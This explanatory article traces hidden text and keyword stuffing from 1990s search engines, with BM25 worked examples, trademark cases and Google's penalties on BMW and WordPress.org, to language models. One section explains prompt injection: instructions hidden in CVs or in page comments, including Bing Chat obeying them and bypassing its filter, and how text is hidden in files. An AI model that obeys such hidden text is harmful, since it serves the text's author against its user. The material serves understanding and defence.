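# Hidden text and keyword stuffing, from search engines to language models

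## How machines score text and what hidden text changes

Hidden text is text in a file that software reads but a person looking at the page does not notice. The usual example is white letters on a white background. People put hidden text into web pages, résumés, academic papers and court filings because software may sort or summarise those documents before anyone reads them, and the extra words may change the outcome. Keyword stuffing is a related practice of adding or repeating words only to make a document score higher in searches for them. People often hide the stuffed words because a paragraph that names the same product forty times would look absurd to visitors.

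Hidden text and keyword stuffing are about as old as web search. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* dates the concept of web spam to 1996 and cites figures that explain its appeal: for 85% of queries, people look only at the first page of results, and they click only the first three to five links. Since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, the software processing the text has often been a language model, which produces text by predicting which words come next. Hidden text can influence language models too, though partly for different reasons. Google's policies now count as spam any technique meant to manipulate its search systems, including their AI-written answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates that clarification to 15 May 2026 and says it introduced no new rules.

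### From a web page to a ranked list

A search engine works in three steps, which Google calls crawling, indexing and serving. A program called a crawler downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Indexing software then analyses each page's text, title and tags, and stores the result in a large database. In its simplest form, the index is like the one at the back of a book, listing the pages that contain each word, but it also records how often the word appears on each page. When someone types a query, the engine looks up the query's words, and a system called a ranker orders the matching pages by how well they fit the query. Google's ranking draws on hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. The effect of hidden text is easiest to see in word counts, the oldest of the factors used in ranking.

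The classic way to turn word counts into a score is TFIDF, which multiplies term frequency by inverse document frequency. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) explains it with the word "apple". If a page of 30 words contains "apple" six times, the term frequency is 6/30, or 0.2. If four of the 40 documents in the collection contain the word, its inverse document frequency is 40/4, or 10. (Most versions take a logarithm of that ratio.) The page then scores 0.2 × 10, or 2, for "apple", and its score for a query is the sum of its scores for each word in the query. Inverse document frequency gives more weight to rare words, because a match on "apple" narrows a search far more than a match on "the".

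A page's author entirely controls term frequency, which is how often a word appears on the page, but has no real control over how many other pages on the web use that word. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described two ways a spammer could exploit term frequency. One is to repeat a few chosen words so that the page scores very high for a few queries. The other, which they called "dumping", is to add many unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries, so that the page scores at least something for many queries.

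### BM25 and a worked example

Under plain TFIDF repetition has no natural limit short of a page made of one word. BM25, a formula that researchers at City University in London developed for a retrieval system named Okapi, sets one. It became a standard scoring method, and Spirin and Han list it among the models whose weaknesses spammers study and exploit. In its common form it reads:

score(D, Q) = sum over the words q in Q of: IDF(q) × f × (k1 + 1) / ( f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / A) )

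The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the document, Q the query and q one word of the query.
- f is the number of times q occurs in D.
- L is the length of D in words, and A is the average length of the documents in the collection.
- IDF(q) is the inverse document frequency of q, usually a logarithm of the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain q.
- k1 sets how quickly further uses of a word stop mattering. At zero, only the presence or absence of the word counts; at a very large value the formula goes back to raw counting.
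- b sets how strongly length counts against a document, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

The textbook section *Okapi BM25* (2008) gives 1.2 to 2 as a reasonable range for k1 when nobody has tuned it to a particular collection. A common choice for b is 0.75.

The part of the formula to the right of IDF(q), here called the term factor, is what the page's author can change. Suppose k1 = 1.2, b = 0.75, and a page has 500 words, which is also the average for the collection. The bracket after k1 then equals 1, and the term factor is 2.2 × f / (f + 1.2). For a word that the page uses twice, this is 4.4 / 3.2, or 1.375. If the owner hides 48 more copies of the word at the bottom, the page grows to 548 words. The length correction then reduces the factor slightly, but it still rises to about 2.14. However often the word is repeated, the factor stays below k1 + 1, which is 2.2.

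The 48 hidden words would have raised plain term frequency from 2/500 to 50/548, almost 23 times as much. They raise the BM25 score by 56%. That can still be enough to outrank a rival page that uses the word twice, but most of the gain comes from the first few copies.

If a word is missing from the page, its factor is 0, and a single hidden mention raises the factor to about 1.0. That is a larger gain than the 0.77 from 48 repetitions of a word already on the page. The comparison assumes the two words are equally rare, and the new word helps only with queries that contain it. Even so, someone with a fixed amount of hidden text gains more by adding new words than by repeating old ones.

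| Hidden addition to the 500-word page | New length | Factor of the word already used twice | Factor of each new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1.375 | 0 |
| 48 more copies of the old word | 548 | 2.14 | 0 |
| One new word, once | 501 | 1.374 | 1.00 |
| 48 new words, once each | 548 | 1.34 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 new words, once each | 5,500 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last row shows why dumping a dictionary into a page works poorly for popular searches. The page becomes eleven times as long as the average, so each word in it counts for little, including the words that the page was really about. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina pointed out that dumping still works for queries with rare terms. If only a couple of pages on the web are relevant, even a page with a low score lands among the top results.

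The ceiling comes from a statistical model of how authors use words. A word's count matters only as evidence that the document is about the word's topic, and after a handful of uses that evidence is nearly complete. The model assumes that authors write for readers. People who hide text exploit this assumption, because the formula doesn't distinguish words that belong to the page from words added for the ranker.

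Search engines also give different weights to separate parts of a page, called fields. The title usually counts for more than the body, and so does anchor text, the clickable words of links that point to the page. Browsers do not display one of these fields, the keywords meta tag, which is a list of terms in the page's code. Spammers filled it so heavily that by 2005, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, search engines gave it low priority or ignored it.

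### Boosting and hiding

*Web Spam Taxonomy* classified these tricks with the help of experts at a large, unnamed search engine company. Its main division is between boosting techniques, which raise a page's score, and hiding techniques, which don't affect the score and only keep people from noticing the boosting.

Boosting covers the words on the page and the links that lead to it. Besides repetition and dumping, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described weaving, which means copying a genuine text such as a news article and scattering keywords through it, and phrase stitching, which means joining sentences from different sources to produce a page quickly. Weaving also dilutes repeated words, so it can get past a filter that looks for plain repetition. Link spam means building or planting links to a page so that it looks important. Search engines had begun to rank pages by links as well as words,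 but Spirin and Han judge that this only partly overcame the spamming of page text. Spammers soon built networks of pages that linked to one another.

One hiding technique, content hiding, makes words or links invisible in the browser, usually by giving them the background's colour. With cloaking, the web server identifies a search engine's crawler by its internet address or the name it announces, and sends it a different document from the one visitors get. With redirection, the crawler indexes a page full of keywords, but a visitor's browser immediately loads another page. Only content hiding keeps the hidden words and the visible page in a single file, so it can also be used in documents such as a résumé or a PDF of a paper, where there is no server to tell one reader from another.

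Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of the web was spam, based on three samples inspected by hand. Spam made up 8.1% and 6.9% of two samples of pages, and 18% of a sample of whole sites. Those figures cover every kind of spam, including link networks. Nobody had published how often spammers used each technique, so the share that was hidden text is unknown.

They deliberately defined spam broadly, as any action meant to make a page seem more relevant or important than its true value justifies. Some search engine optimisers, the consultants who help sites rank higher, wanted to count only keywords unrelated to the page's topic. The disagreement matters for hidden text because the hidden words may be true. If a plumber in Leeds hides "plumber Leeds" a hundred times on a page, the page becomes no more useful, so this is spam under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

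### Extracted text and the rendered page

Content can be hidden because a document exists in two forms: the rendered page, which a person sees on screen or on paper, and the extracted text, which software pulls out of the file. Extraction often ignores everything about how the text looks.

Web browsers can return a page's text with or without hidden elements. According to MDN's *Node*, a page in a reference manual for web developers, an element's textContent includes all the text inside it, even text that the styling hides, while innerText leaves hidden elements out. Producing innerText takes more work because the browser has to take the styling into account and work out the layout. It also doesn't exclude all hidden text. White words on a white background still appear in innerText because the browser treats them as displayed.

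Google renders pages as it crawls them, running their scripts in a recent version of its Chrome browser. Google says it does this because many sites load their content by script and would otherwise look empty. Rendering a page also lets software compare the words in the file with the words on the screen, which a program that only extracts text cannot do.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort the methods of hiding text in PDF files by size, colour, position and layer. Most of this also applies to web pages. Tiny text has a font size of about one to three points, or zero. At one point, a line is roughly a third of a millimetre high and looks like a smudge or a ruled line. Coloured text matches or nearly matches the background. Positioned text lies beyond the edge of the page or behind an image. PDF layers can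 hold words that an extractor picks up but a viewer never displays.

Text can also be hidden in the file's markup, the code around the visible words. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) lists code comments, metadata, elements set not to display, and zero-width characters, which are present in the file but take up no space on the screen. It also lists look-alike letters from other alphabets. These work differently, because the reader can still see the word but the filter fails to recognise it.

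Barach notes that hidden text must survive extraction and stay invisible on the rendered page, whatever method is used to hide it. Some methods survive extraction better than others. A comment survives only if the extraction software is crude enough to keep comments. White text survives almost any extraction that ignores colour, and an attacker can make it with just a word processor.

Plenty of hidden text is legitimate. Google exempts sections that open when clicked, slideshows, notes that appear under the cursor, and text for the screen readers that blind people use. Its rule covers content placed solely to manipulate search engines and not for visitors to see easily. The rule is harder to automate than it looks, because software can measure font size far more easily than it can determine purpose.

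### Why a language model can take a document for an order

A keyword ranker only counts the words in an instruction to rank a text first, but a language model can follow the instruction because of how an application gives the model its task.

Suppose a company wants a model to grade job applications. Its developers write an instruction that describes the job and asks for a score. For each applicant, their program extracts the text of the CV, adds it to the instruction and sends both to the model as one prompt. Extraction removes font size and colour, so a one-point line in white and the applicant's name in bold both reach the model as plain text. The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what should follow.

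If the CV contains a hidden sentence addressed to the grader, the model receives two passages that look like instructions, one from the company and one from the applicant, and it sometimes follows the applicant's. This is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. It means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model serves the text's author instead of the model's user.

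David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 for security staff who assumed they had met the problem before. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. The article concludes that developers may therefore never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

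Developers train modern models with role tags, which mark whether a stretch of text comes from the operator, the user, the model itself or an outside source such as a web page. The model should take information from outside sources but never follow their instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these tags as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

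Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside several models for the reason. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to text whose style conflicted with its tag, and found that style outweighed the tag. When text that sounded like a user's request was placed under the tag for outside material, the classifier still identified it mostly as coming from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate also rose with role confusion, from 2% where the classifier found the least to 70% where it found the most.

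Barach divides a prompt into a region for the operator's instructions and a region for the candidate's text, and says that an injection requires some of the candidate's text to end up in the instruction region. This always happens when a program simply pastes the two together. But the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that the regions are less distinct inside the model than in the developer's design, and that text in the candidate's region can still act as an instruction.

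### Commands, claims and keywords

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection and named it. Until then, most discussion of prompt injection had pictured a user typing malicious instructions into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model connected to a search engine or an inbox also reads text by strangers, who could plant instructions there without touching the victim's computer. The term covers all hidden text in documents and web pages that is aimed at a language model.

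In one test, the researchers used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions into comments in a page's code, where a visitor would not see them, and the chatbot followed them, tending to do so for the rest of the conversation. Requests that the chatbot's filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they came from a page. The researchers demonstrated the attack on only a handful of cases and gave no success rates, so they showed that it was possible but not how often it would work.

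Greshake and colleagues also noted that an attacker could use ordinary search engine tricks to get a poisoned page retrieved. In AI search, a language model reads retrieved web pages and writes an answer from them. Hidden text may therefore have to match the query to get the page retrieved, and then influence the model that reads it.

Hidden text need not contain a command. In a study of real résumés, Zhang and colleagues distinguish instruction injection, which gives the model an explicit order, from data injection, which gives it only keywords or claims meant to sway the result. A line telling the grader to award full marks is an instruction injection. A hidden list of programming languages that the applicant may or may not know is a data injection, and a keyword stuffer in the 1990s would have written the same list.

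Instruction injection depends on the model treating text from a document's author as if it were an instruction from its user. Training or labelling that helped the model tell the two apart would weaken the attack. Data injection works even without this mistake, because the user has asked the model to weigh the evidence in the document, and some of that evidence is hidden from human readers. A model that never followed instructions in a document could still give a candidate credit for skills listed only in a CV's hidden text.

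## The Heaven's Gate website and the keyword-counting search engines of the 1990s

One such list belonged to Heaven's Gate, a religious group near San Diego that expected a spacecraft to carry its members away from Earth. In March 1997, 39 of them died in a mass suicide. In *Keyword Spamming*, Stanley called the group's website a classic example of the practice. The article appeared later that year in Ariadne, a web magazine for librarians and other information professionals, and drew on a report in Macworld.

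The group hid words in two places. One was the page's keywords meta tag, which browsers do not display. Its 73 entries included only 12 different terms. Eleven of them, including "ufo", "space alien", "angels" and "end times", each appeared six times in a row, and "millennium" appeared seven times. The other was near the bottom of the page, where the group added many more keywords in black letters on a black background. Visitors didn't see these words, but search engines indexed them from the page's HTML, its underlying code.

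According to Stanley, the terms in the tag were popular searches, and anyone looking for "millennium" or "extraterrestrial" would probably have found the site near the top of the results. Stanley gave no rankings, so the article is better evidence of what the group did than of how well the tactic worked.

Most of the terms in the tag described the site, so much of the list would not have counted as spam under the optimisers' narrow definition. Stanley worried more about authors who filled their tags with words about sex and pornography, whatever their pages contained, because so many people searched for those words.

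### What the engines counted

Search Engine Watch's *How Search Engines Rank Web Pages* summed up the ranking rules of the time as the "location/frequency method". An engine ranked a page higher if the searcher's words appeared in its title or near the top, and if they made up a large share of its text. Every major engine followed this method to some degree but added rules of its own. Excite, for example, slightly boosted pages with many links pointing to them.

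Search Engine Watch grew out of an experiment by its founder, Danny Sullivan, a former newspaper journalist who had joined a company that built websites in southern California. A client had complained about its poor ranking, and Sullivan found little research that explained it. From January to April 1996 Sullivan altered the company's own site, InfoPages, and tracked its place in searches for "Orange County". PPC Land's *Danny Sullivan republishes 30 year old search engine guide from 1996* (2026) describes the three tests:

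- Sullivan put "Orange County" in the page's title and opening text. The site rose to the top of WebCrawler for a time and reached third place on Lycos.
- Sullivan hid nine repetitions of the phrase in comments in the page's code. The site went to the top of Excite but moved little on the other engines.
- Sullivan added meta tags. The rankings did not measurably change.

Excite's response is the clearest evidence from the period that hidden words alone could put a page first. Sullivan called it "a sad indication that the engine can easily be tricked." The failures are harder to interpret because some engines were slow to update. In mid-April, WebCrawler's catalogue still had nothing collected after February, and AltaVista had a similar delay. Sullivan added the meta tags in late March and published the results on 17 April, so those two engines had probably not indexed the tags yet. The delay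 may also partly explain the weak response to the hidden repetitions, which Sullivan added in mid-February.

The engines' help pages described some of their rules. According to its help page, WebCrawler divided a word's occurrences by the total number of words on the page, which is plain term frequency without the ceiling that BM25 puts on repetition. AltaVista favoured pages where the searcher's words came early and close together. These explanations were incomplete, since Sullivan saw pages with identical scores from the same engine appear in a different order.

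Two years later, Pringle, Allison and Dowe (1998), in *What is a tall poppy among web pages?*, tried to infer the rules from a much larger sample. They took 50 words from recent searches on the Magellan search engine, ran each one on AltaVista, Excite, Infoseek and Lycos, and collected up to 200 results per word from each engine. They added an equal number of pages that the same engine had returned for other words, which gave up to 20,000 items per engine. For every page they recorded eight features, such as its length and how often the word appeared in the title, the meta tags and the whole file.

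For each engine, a program then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests chosen to separate the pages the engine had returned for a word from those it had not. On all four engines, the most informative test was how many times the word appeared in the file, including in meta tags and in text the same colour as the background. Pringle and colleagues noticed pages with same-colour text in their data and deliberately left them in.

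The trees also suggested that repeating the search word too often could hurt a page. Among long pages that contained the word, Lycos had returned 449 of the 465 with fewer than 171 uses, but only 83 of the 182 with more. AltaVista had returned 566 of the 593 with fewer than 120 uses, but only 46 of the 151 with more. Pringle and colleagues took this as a sign of measures against spam. They warned that the exact thresholds came from the pages in the sample and might not be the ones the engines used. The study covered only whether a page appeared in the results, not how high it ranked.

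### Repetition limits and tiny text

The practice was by then called "spamdexing". Wikipedia's *Spamdexing* traces the earliest known use of the word to Eric Convey's article "Porn sneaks way back on Web" in the Boston Herald of 22 May 1996. Convey wrote that it combined "spamming" and "indexing", and applied it to site operators who loaded their pages with hundreds of extraneous terms so that search engines would list them among legitimate addresses.

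The first countermeasures targeted obvious repetition. Stanley reported that some engines ignored keywords that appeared more than six or seven times in a row, and that Lycos had begun to give lower priority to pages with long strings of repeated words. Page authors responded by changing the word order. A page that had listed "London" three times and then "hotels" three times could alternate the two words instead. This removed the runs that the filter looked for without changing the total for each word, so the page kept its score.

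A limit on how many times a page could use a word would have caught the alternating list. The results of Pringle and colleagues suggest that Lycos and AltaVista did penalise high totals, but the thresholds appear to have been so high that a page could repeat a word dozens of times without reaching them.

Infoseek led website authors to believe that they should use a keyword fewer than seven times. According to PPC Land, Infoseek warned in 1996 that it would ignore a meta description that used a keyword more than seven times. By October 1997 the company was denying any fixed limit. Its product manager, Sue LaChance Porter, told Search Engine Watch's *The Search Engine Update* (1997) that "at some point we'd just stop counting". The newsletter called the number seven a myth that had emerged from Infoseek's old help files. In the sample of Pringle and colleagues, Infoseek returned none of the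 15 pages in one group that used the search word 12 or more times in their meta tags, which is consistent with both the 1996 warning and LaChance Porter's account.

No term in the Heaven's Gate tag appeared more than seven times, and 11 of the 12 appeared exactly six times. The tag's author may well have known about the supposed limit.

Counting repetitions could not show that the black text at the bottom of the page was hidden. To detect that, an engine had to compare the colour of the letters with the background colour, or a person had to look at the page. *Brookfield Communications, Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corp* (King, 2000), a law journal's analysis of a trademark case, quoted several engines' published policies from November 1999. Only HotBot's mentioned text size or colour, saying that it would significantly downgrade a page for using "words that cannot be read due to their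 small size or color", repetition, or meta tags unrelated to the page's content.

HotBot lowered offending pages in its rankings by hand, according to King, and Search Engine Watch noted that engines found spam partly by following up complaints. AltaVista said it used special software to detect needless repetition. Yahoo then supplied almost half of the traffic that search services sent to websites. It was a directory whose staff visited each suggested site and chose its category. Hidden words could have little effect there, because the staff judged each site as a visitor would see it.

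| Service | Treatment of repeated or hidden words | Keywords meta tag, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AltaVista | Kept pages with needless repetition out of its index | Indexed, with a small effect on ranking |
| Excite | Ranked a page first after nine hidden repetitions in 1996 | Not indexed |
| HotBot | Downgraded repetition and text too small or faint to read | Gave a slight boost |
| Infoseek | Stopped counting repeated words in the tag at an unstated point | Gave a slight boost |
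| Lycos | Gave lower priority to long strings of repeated words | Sources disagree |
| Yahoo | Staff reviewed each site | Not used |

King wrote that meta tags could raise a page's ranking on Lycos, while Search Engine Watch said that Lycos did not read them at all. King seems to have treated Lycos and HotBot, which Lycos owned, as having the same policy. Pringle and colleagues' sample suggested that Lycos gave meta tags some weight, but Lycos had replaced its search algorithm in September 1997, and their data may describe the older one.

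### Rivals' names in meta tags

A business could also put a competitor's name in its tags to try to appear when people searched for that competitor. The first US trademark complaints over this date from mid-1997. In one, the law firm Oppedahl & Larson sued the operators of several websites that had its name in their meta tags, though the sites had nothing to do with the practice of law. The defendants settled and accepted a permanent injunction. According to King, this was the only early case to concern meta tags alone. In most of the others, the defendant had also used the trademark in a domain name or in visible text.

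One early case did involve hidden text in the body of a page. In 1997 Playboy Enterprises sued a company that had used Playboy's trademarks in domain names and in "buried code", the lawyers' term for a word repeated in the same colour as the background. A federal court in California ordered the company to stop both. In 1998 a Virginia court awarded Playboy $3 million against another operator after finding that the operator had used deceptive tactics to lure customers to its site.

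Trademark law protects buyers from confusion about who makes or sponsors a product, and these rulings did not settle how it applies to words in meta tags, which buyers do not see. The most influential answer came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, in *Brookfield Communications, Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corporation* (1999). Brookfield sold a film database called MovieBuff. West Coast, a chain of more than 500 video rental stores, planned to offer a similar database at moviebuff.com. Brookfield asked for an order to stop West Coast from using the name in its web address or in "buried code or metatags".

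The court granted a preliminary injunction that a lower court had refused. It held that the web address would probably confuse people about who ran the site. For the meta tags, it relied on a different theory, "initial interest confusion". Someone who searched for "MovieBuff" might find West Coast's site in the results and visit it, knowing whose site it was. West Coast would still have gained a visitor through the reputation of Brookfield's product, and the court held that this was enough.

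The court compared the tag to a misleading road sign. In its example, the video chain Blockbuster puts up a billboard that directs drivers to a West Coast store at exit 7, where there is only a Blockbuster. Drivers who take the exit will see that they are at the wrong store, but some will rent from it anyway because going back is a nuisance.

King objected that going back on the web takes only a few clicks. In King's version of the comparison, one billboard lists both stores at the same exit, and a driver can reach either just as easily. King also argued that people who search for a brand often want to see similar products, so a rule against using rivals' names would reduce their choice. King thought it would be better for search engines to stop relying on the tags, as competition for users was already pushing them to do. That argument is strong for engines such as Excite, which had stopped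 indexing the tag, but weaker for AltaVista, where the words in a tag could still bring up a page even if they hardly affected its ranking.

*Metatags and Trademark Infringement* (A.M., 2008) reported that numerous courts had since relied on *Brookfield* to uphold trademark claims on the internet. The IP Law Blog presumed that the rule also covered hidden text. This is plausible because the court's earlier temporary order against West Coast had named buried code as well as meta tags.

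Other rulings limited its reach. In the Ninth Circuit's *Playboy Enterprises, Inc. v. Welles* (2002), Playboy objected to the words "Playboy" and "Playmate" in the meta tags of Terri Welles, its Playmate of the Year for 1981. The court allowed them as nominative use, which means using a trademark to refer to its owner's product. The Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions notes that Welles had not repeated the words extensively in the tags. Samson's *Brookfield Communications Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corp* mentions a later case in which a court found no infringement when an unauthorised reseller put a manufacturer's trademarks in the tags of a site that sold both the manufacturer's goods and those of its competitors.

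Judge Berzon of the Ninth Circuit also questioned *Brookfield* in 2004, writing separately in a case about banner advertisements that appeared when people searched for Playboy's trademarks. According to the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions, she saw no confusion when a consumer knowingly chose a competitor's clearly labelled site. The court moved closer to that position in 2011, in a dispute over advertisements triggered by a rival's name. It ruled that a trademark owner must show "likely confusion, not mere diversion", as Finnegan (2011) reported. In *Lerner & Rowe PC v. Brown Engstrand & Shely LLC* (2024), the court rejected a law firm's claim against a competitor that had bought advertisements to appear in searches for the firm's name, partly because the advertisements were clearly labelled. These two rulings concerned advertisements, so neither overturned the holding on meta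 tags, but West Coast's tags had threatened to do little more than divert people looking for Brookfield.

### The end of the keywords tag

Search engines had meanwhile made the legal question largely irrelevant to rankings. Excite said in 1999 that it did not index the keywords tag because its contents were "not always reliable" and might not reflect the site. Other companies followed, often without announcing it.

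Google (2009) stated on 21 September of that year that its web search ignored the keywords tag completely. It gave the example of a business owner, Alice, who finds her company's name in the keywords tag of a competitor, Bob, and said she need not worry. Google had stopped using the tag many years earlier, after site owners stuffed it with often irrelevant keywords that visitors never saw. It still used a different tag, the description, for some of the short summaries under its search results, but not for ranking.

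Experienced optimisers had known this for years. Search Engine Roundtable's *News Flash* (2009) suggested that Google made its statement partly because people kept suing each other over the tag. Under *Brookfield*, a company could be sued for putting a rival's name in a field that the largest search engine did not read. Google later added a note to the statement saying it still did not support the tag.

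A search engine could ignore the keywords tag with little loss, because visitors never saw its contents and the engine could still rank the page by its body text. But the black words on the Heaven's Gate page were in the body text, along with the words that visitors read, so an engine had to identify them before it could ignore them.

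## BMW's removal from Google in 2006 and the policing of hidden text

In early 2006, a script at www.bmw.de/bmw-neuwagen.html immediately sent browsers to BMW's ordinary page about its cars. Google's crawler instead collected the page at the original address, which *Google Puts the Brakes On BMW's Ranking* (Bailor, 2006) described as text-heavy and repeating words such as "Neuwagen", German for "new car". Most crawlers of the period did not run scripts, so they stayed on the first page and indexed its words. Search engines call this a doorway page, because it exists to rank for a search and then pass the visitor on.

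Matt Cutts, a Google engineer who worked on web spam, announced in *Ramping up on international webspam* on 4 February 2006 that Google had removed all of bmw.de from its index and would soon remove Ricoh's German site for similar reasons. He had warned in January that the company would look harder at sites in languages other than English. Pages on bmw.de had broken Google's rule against showing search engines different content from what users see. Before the site could return, Google expected BMW to explain who had made the pages and to assure it that they would not reappear. Google let the site back in after about three days, on the evening of 7 February, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *BMW German Back in the Index* (2006).

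BMW denied manipulating anything. It told The Irish Times that one doorway page, which repeated the German word for "used car" and led to BMW's used-car sales, was there so that people looking for a second-hand BMW would find a list of dealerships (*Google removes BMW from results*). BMW saw no deception because the words were true, which is the same narrow definition of spam that optimisers used. Netbooster, the agency that built the pages, argued that search engines could not otherwise read the site because of how it was programmed, according to Osborne Clarke's *BMW site blacklisting raises issues*.

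Netbooster's argument has some merit, since a crawler that cannot run scripts or read images may find almost nothing to index. But Google already accepted a remedy, which was to offer a text version of the same content. When a reader asked about sites built in Flash, a format for animated pages that search engines read poorly, Cutts replied in *Recent reinclusions* that doing this was common and nothing to worry about. BMW's doorway pages went beyond this because they repeated search terms instead of presenting the visible page's content as text.

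The quick return caused more complaints than the ban. Readers of Cutts's blog wrote that their own small sites had been missing for months and that nobody at Google would tell them why. Cutts answered that Google had to weigh removing spam against removing sites that many people search for by name. Search Engine Watch's *Google Bans BMW Germany, Ricoh Germany* (2006) had predicted a quick return for the same reason. BMW had also begun deleting the pages before the ban, on the Thursday by its own account, after noticing criticism on blogs. Another carmaker, whose European site had hidden text on its front page, was removed for 28 days of a planned 30, and Google ended the removal early only because the text was gone. BMW's prompt cleanup therefore explains part of why it returned sooner, but small site owners who didn't know what they had done wrong couldn't do the same.

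### The hidden links on WordPress.org

A year earlier Google had dealt with WordPress.org, the home page of the free blogging software WordPress, which was popular because many bloggers who used the software linked to it. In March 2005 the blogger Andy Baio found that the site also held articles on subjects such as mortgages, asbestos and diabetes. Search Engine Watch's *WordPress Caught Spamming After Enlisting To Fight Spam* put the number of pages at nearly 200,000.

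Anyone who reached the articles could read them, but the site hid the links to them. The links were at the bottom of the home page, labelled with subjects such as credit, health and insurance, and a style rule pushed them 9,000 pixels off the screen. Crawlers ignored the styling, followed the links and indexed the articles.

Each article carried Google advertisements, which earned money for a company called Hot Nacho whenever someone clicked. On one service, advertisers were paying up to $52.08 a click for "mesothelioma", an asbestos-related cancer, because lawyers wanted clients with the disease. Hot Nacho paid WordPress.org a flat fee to host the pages. Matthew Mullenweg, who ran the site, said donations had been falling while expenses rose. He later said that the hidden links were wrong and that he had added them himself, but he never explained to Search Engine Watch why he hid them.

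Google and Yahoo removed the articles within about a day of Baio's report. Google also penalised WordPress.org's home page, which vanished from searches for "WordPress", but left other pages of the site alone. It restored the home page's standing after the site was clean, according to padawan.info's *Matt Mullenweg draws wordpress.org in muddy waters* (2005). Google removed BMW's whole site, it seems partly for a technical reason. The WordPress.org articles were in one directory that Google could remove separately, whereas Cutts explained that BMW's doorway pages were at the top level with the rest of the site.

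### Why links did not put an end to stuffing

Hot Nacho could have put the same articles on a new site for very little money, but WordPress.org was worth paying for because other sites linked to it. Under PageRank, Google's original method of scoring links, each page divides its score among the pages it links to, so a link is worth the most when it comes from a page with a high score and few other links. Getting strangers to link to a page is much harder than adding words to it. A page with forty copies of "mortgages" and no links could now rank below a well-linked page that used the word twice.

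Links mainly measure how important a page is, and a search engine still needs words to decide which searches the page fits. A site with plenty of links could gain a lot from extra words. WordPress.org was one such site. In *WordPress Under Fire for Search-Engine Spamming*, Hicks (2005) found two of its article pages in 26th and 29th place on Yahoo for "pet insurance", a subject on which a site about blogging software had no authority. BMW's case was probably similar, since a famous carmaker has plenty of links and lacked only text that a crawler could read.

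Spammers also manufactured links by building link farms, buying expired addresses that other sites still linked to, and posting links in blog comments. Spirin and Han cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 were pornographic sites that had reached those positions by manipulating both text and links, so search engines needed a way to recognise spam.

### Detecting spam from a page's words

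Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tried to detect spam pages from their text alone. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from the 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and judged each page in it by hand. They labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. The true share on the web was probably higher, because MSN's crawler already screened out some spam.

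They then measured features that might separate the spam from the rest. The table gives the main ones, with typical values for all the English pages in the crawl.

| Feature | Typical page (median) | Where spam was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 281 | Longer pages, though spam was under half in almost every range |
| Words in the title | About 5 | 24 or more, where most pages were spam |
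| Average word length | 5 letters | 8 letters (half were spam) and 10 (all were) |
| Visible content as a share of the file | About 10% | Higher shares |
| Compression ratio | 2.1 | 4 or more, where 70% were spam |
| Share of the page's words that are among the 200 commonest | About 38% | Low shares |
| Share of the 500 commonest words that the page uses | 13% | 75% or more |

Long average words came from spammers who ran search terms together, as in "freepictures", to catch people who left out the space.

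The compression ratio is the size of a page divided by its size after compression with gzip, a standard program. Gzip replaces a repeated stretch of text with a short reference to the earlier copy, so a repetitive page shrinks a lot. The alternating lists of "London" and "hotels" that got past the filters of the 1990s also compress very well, so the measure catches them.

Ntoulas and colleagues found that spam was more common on pages with a high share of visible content. They had tested this measure because spammers stuffed keywords into comments, image descriptions and meta tags, which should have lowered the share. But ordinary pages consist mostly of code for layout and scripts, and spammers who wrote only for crawlers did not bother with design. The measure counts all words outside the markup as visible, whatever their colour, so white text on a white background would have raised the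 share.

Another group of features tested whether the words came in a plausible order. The program cut each page into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and looked up how common each sequence was in the whole collection. The page's score was:

score = −(1/k) × sum of log P(sequence), over all k sequences on the page

Here P is the sequence's share of all the sequences in the collection. A high score means the page consists of rare sequences, such as words drawn at random from a dictionary. Spam was more common among pages with very high or very low scores. The low-scoring spam probably repeated stock phrases.

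No single feature identified spam well enough on its own. Compression, the best of them, caught only 660 of the 2,364 spam pages and misjudged 12.0% of the sample, compared with 13.8% for a program that called every page legitimate. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore combined the features in a decision tree, the same kind of model that Pringle and colleagues had used to study the engines of 1998. They trained it on nine tenths of the sample, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every page.

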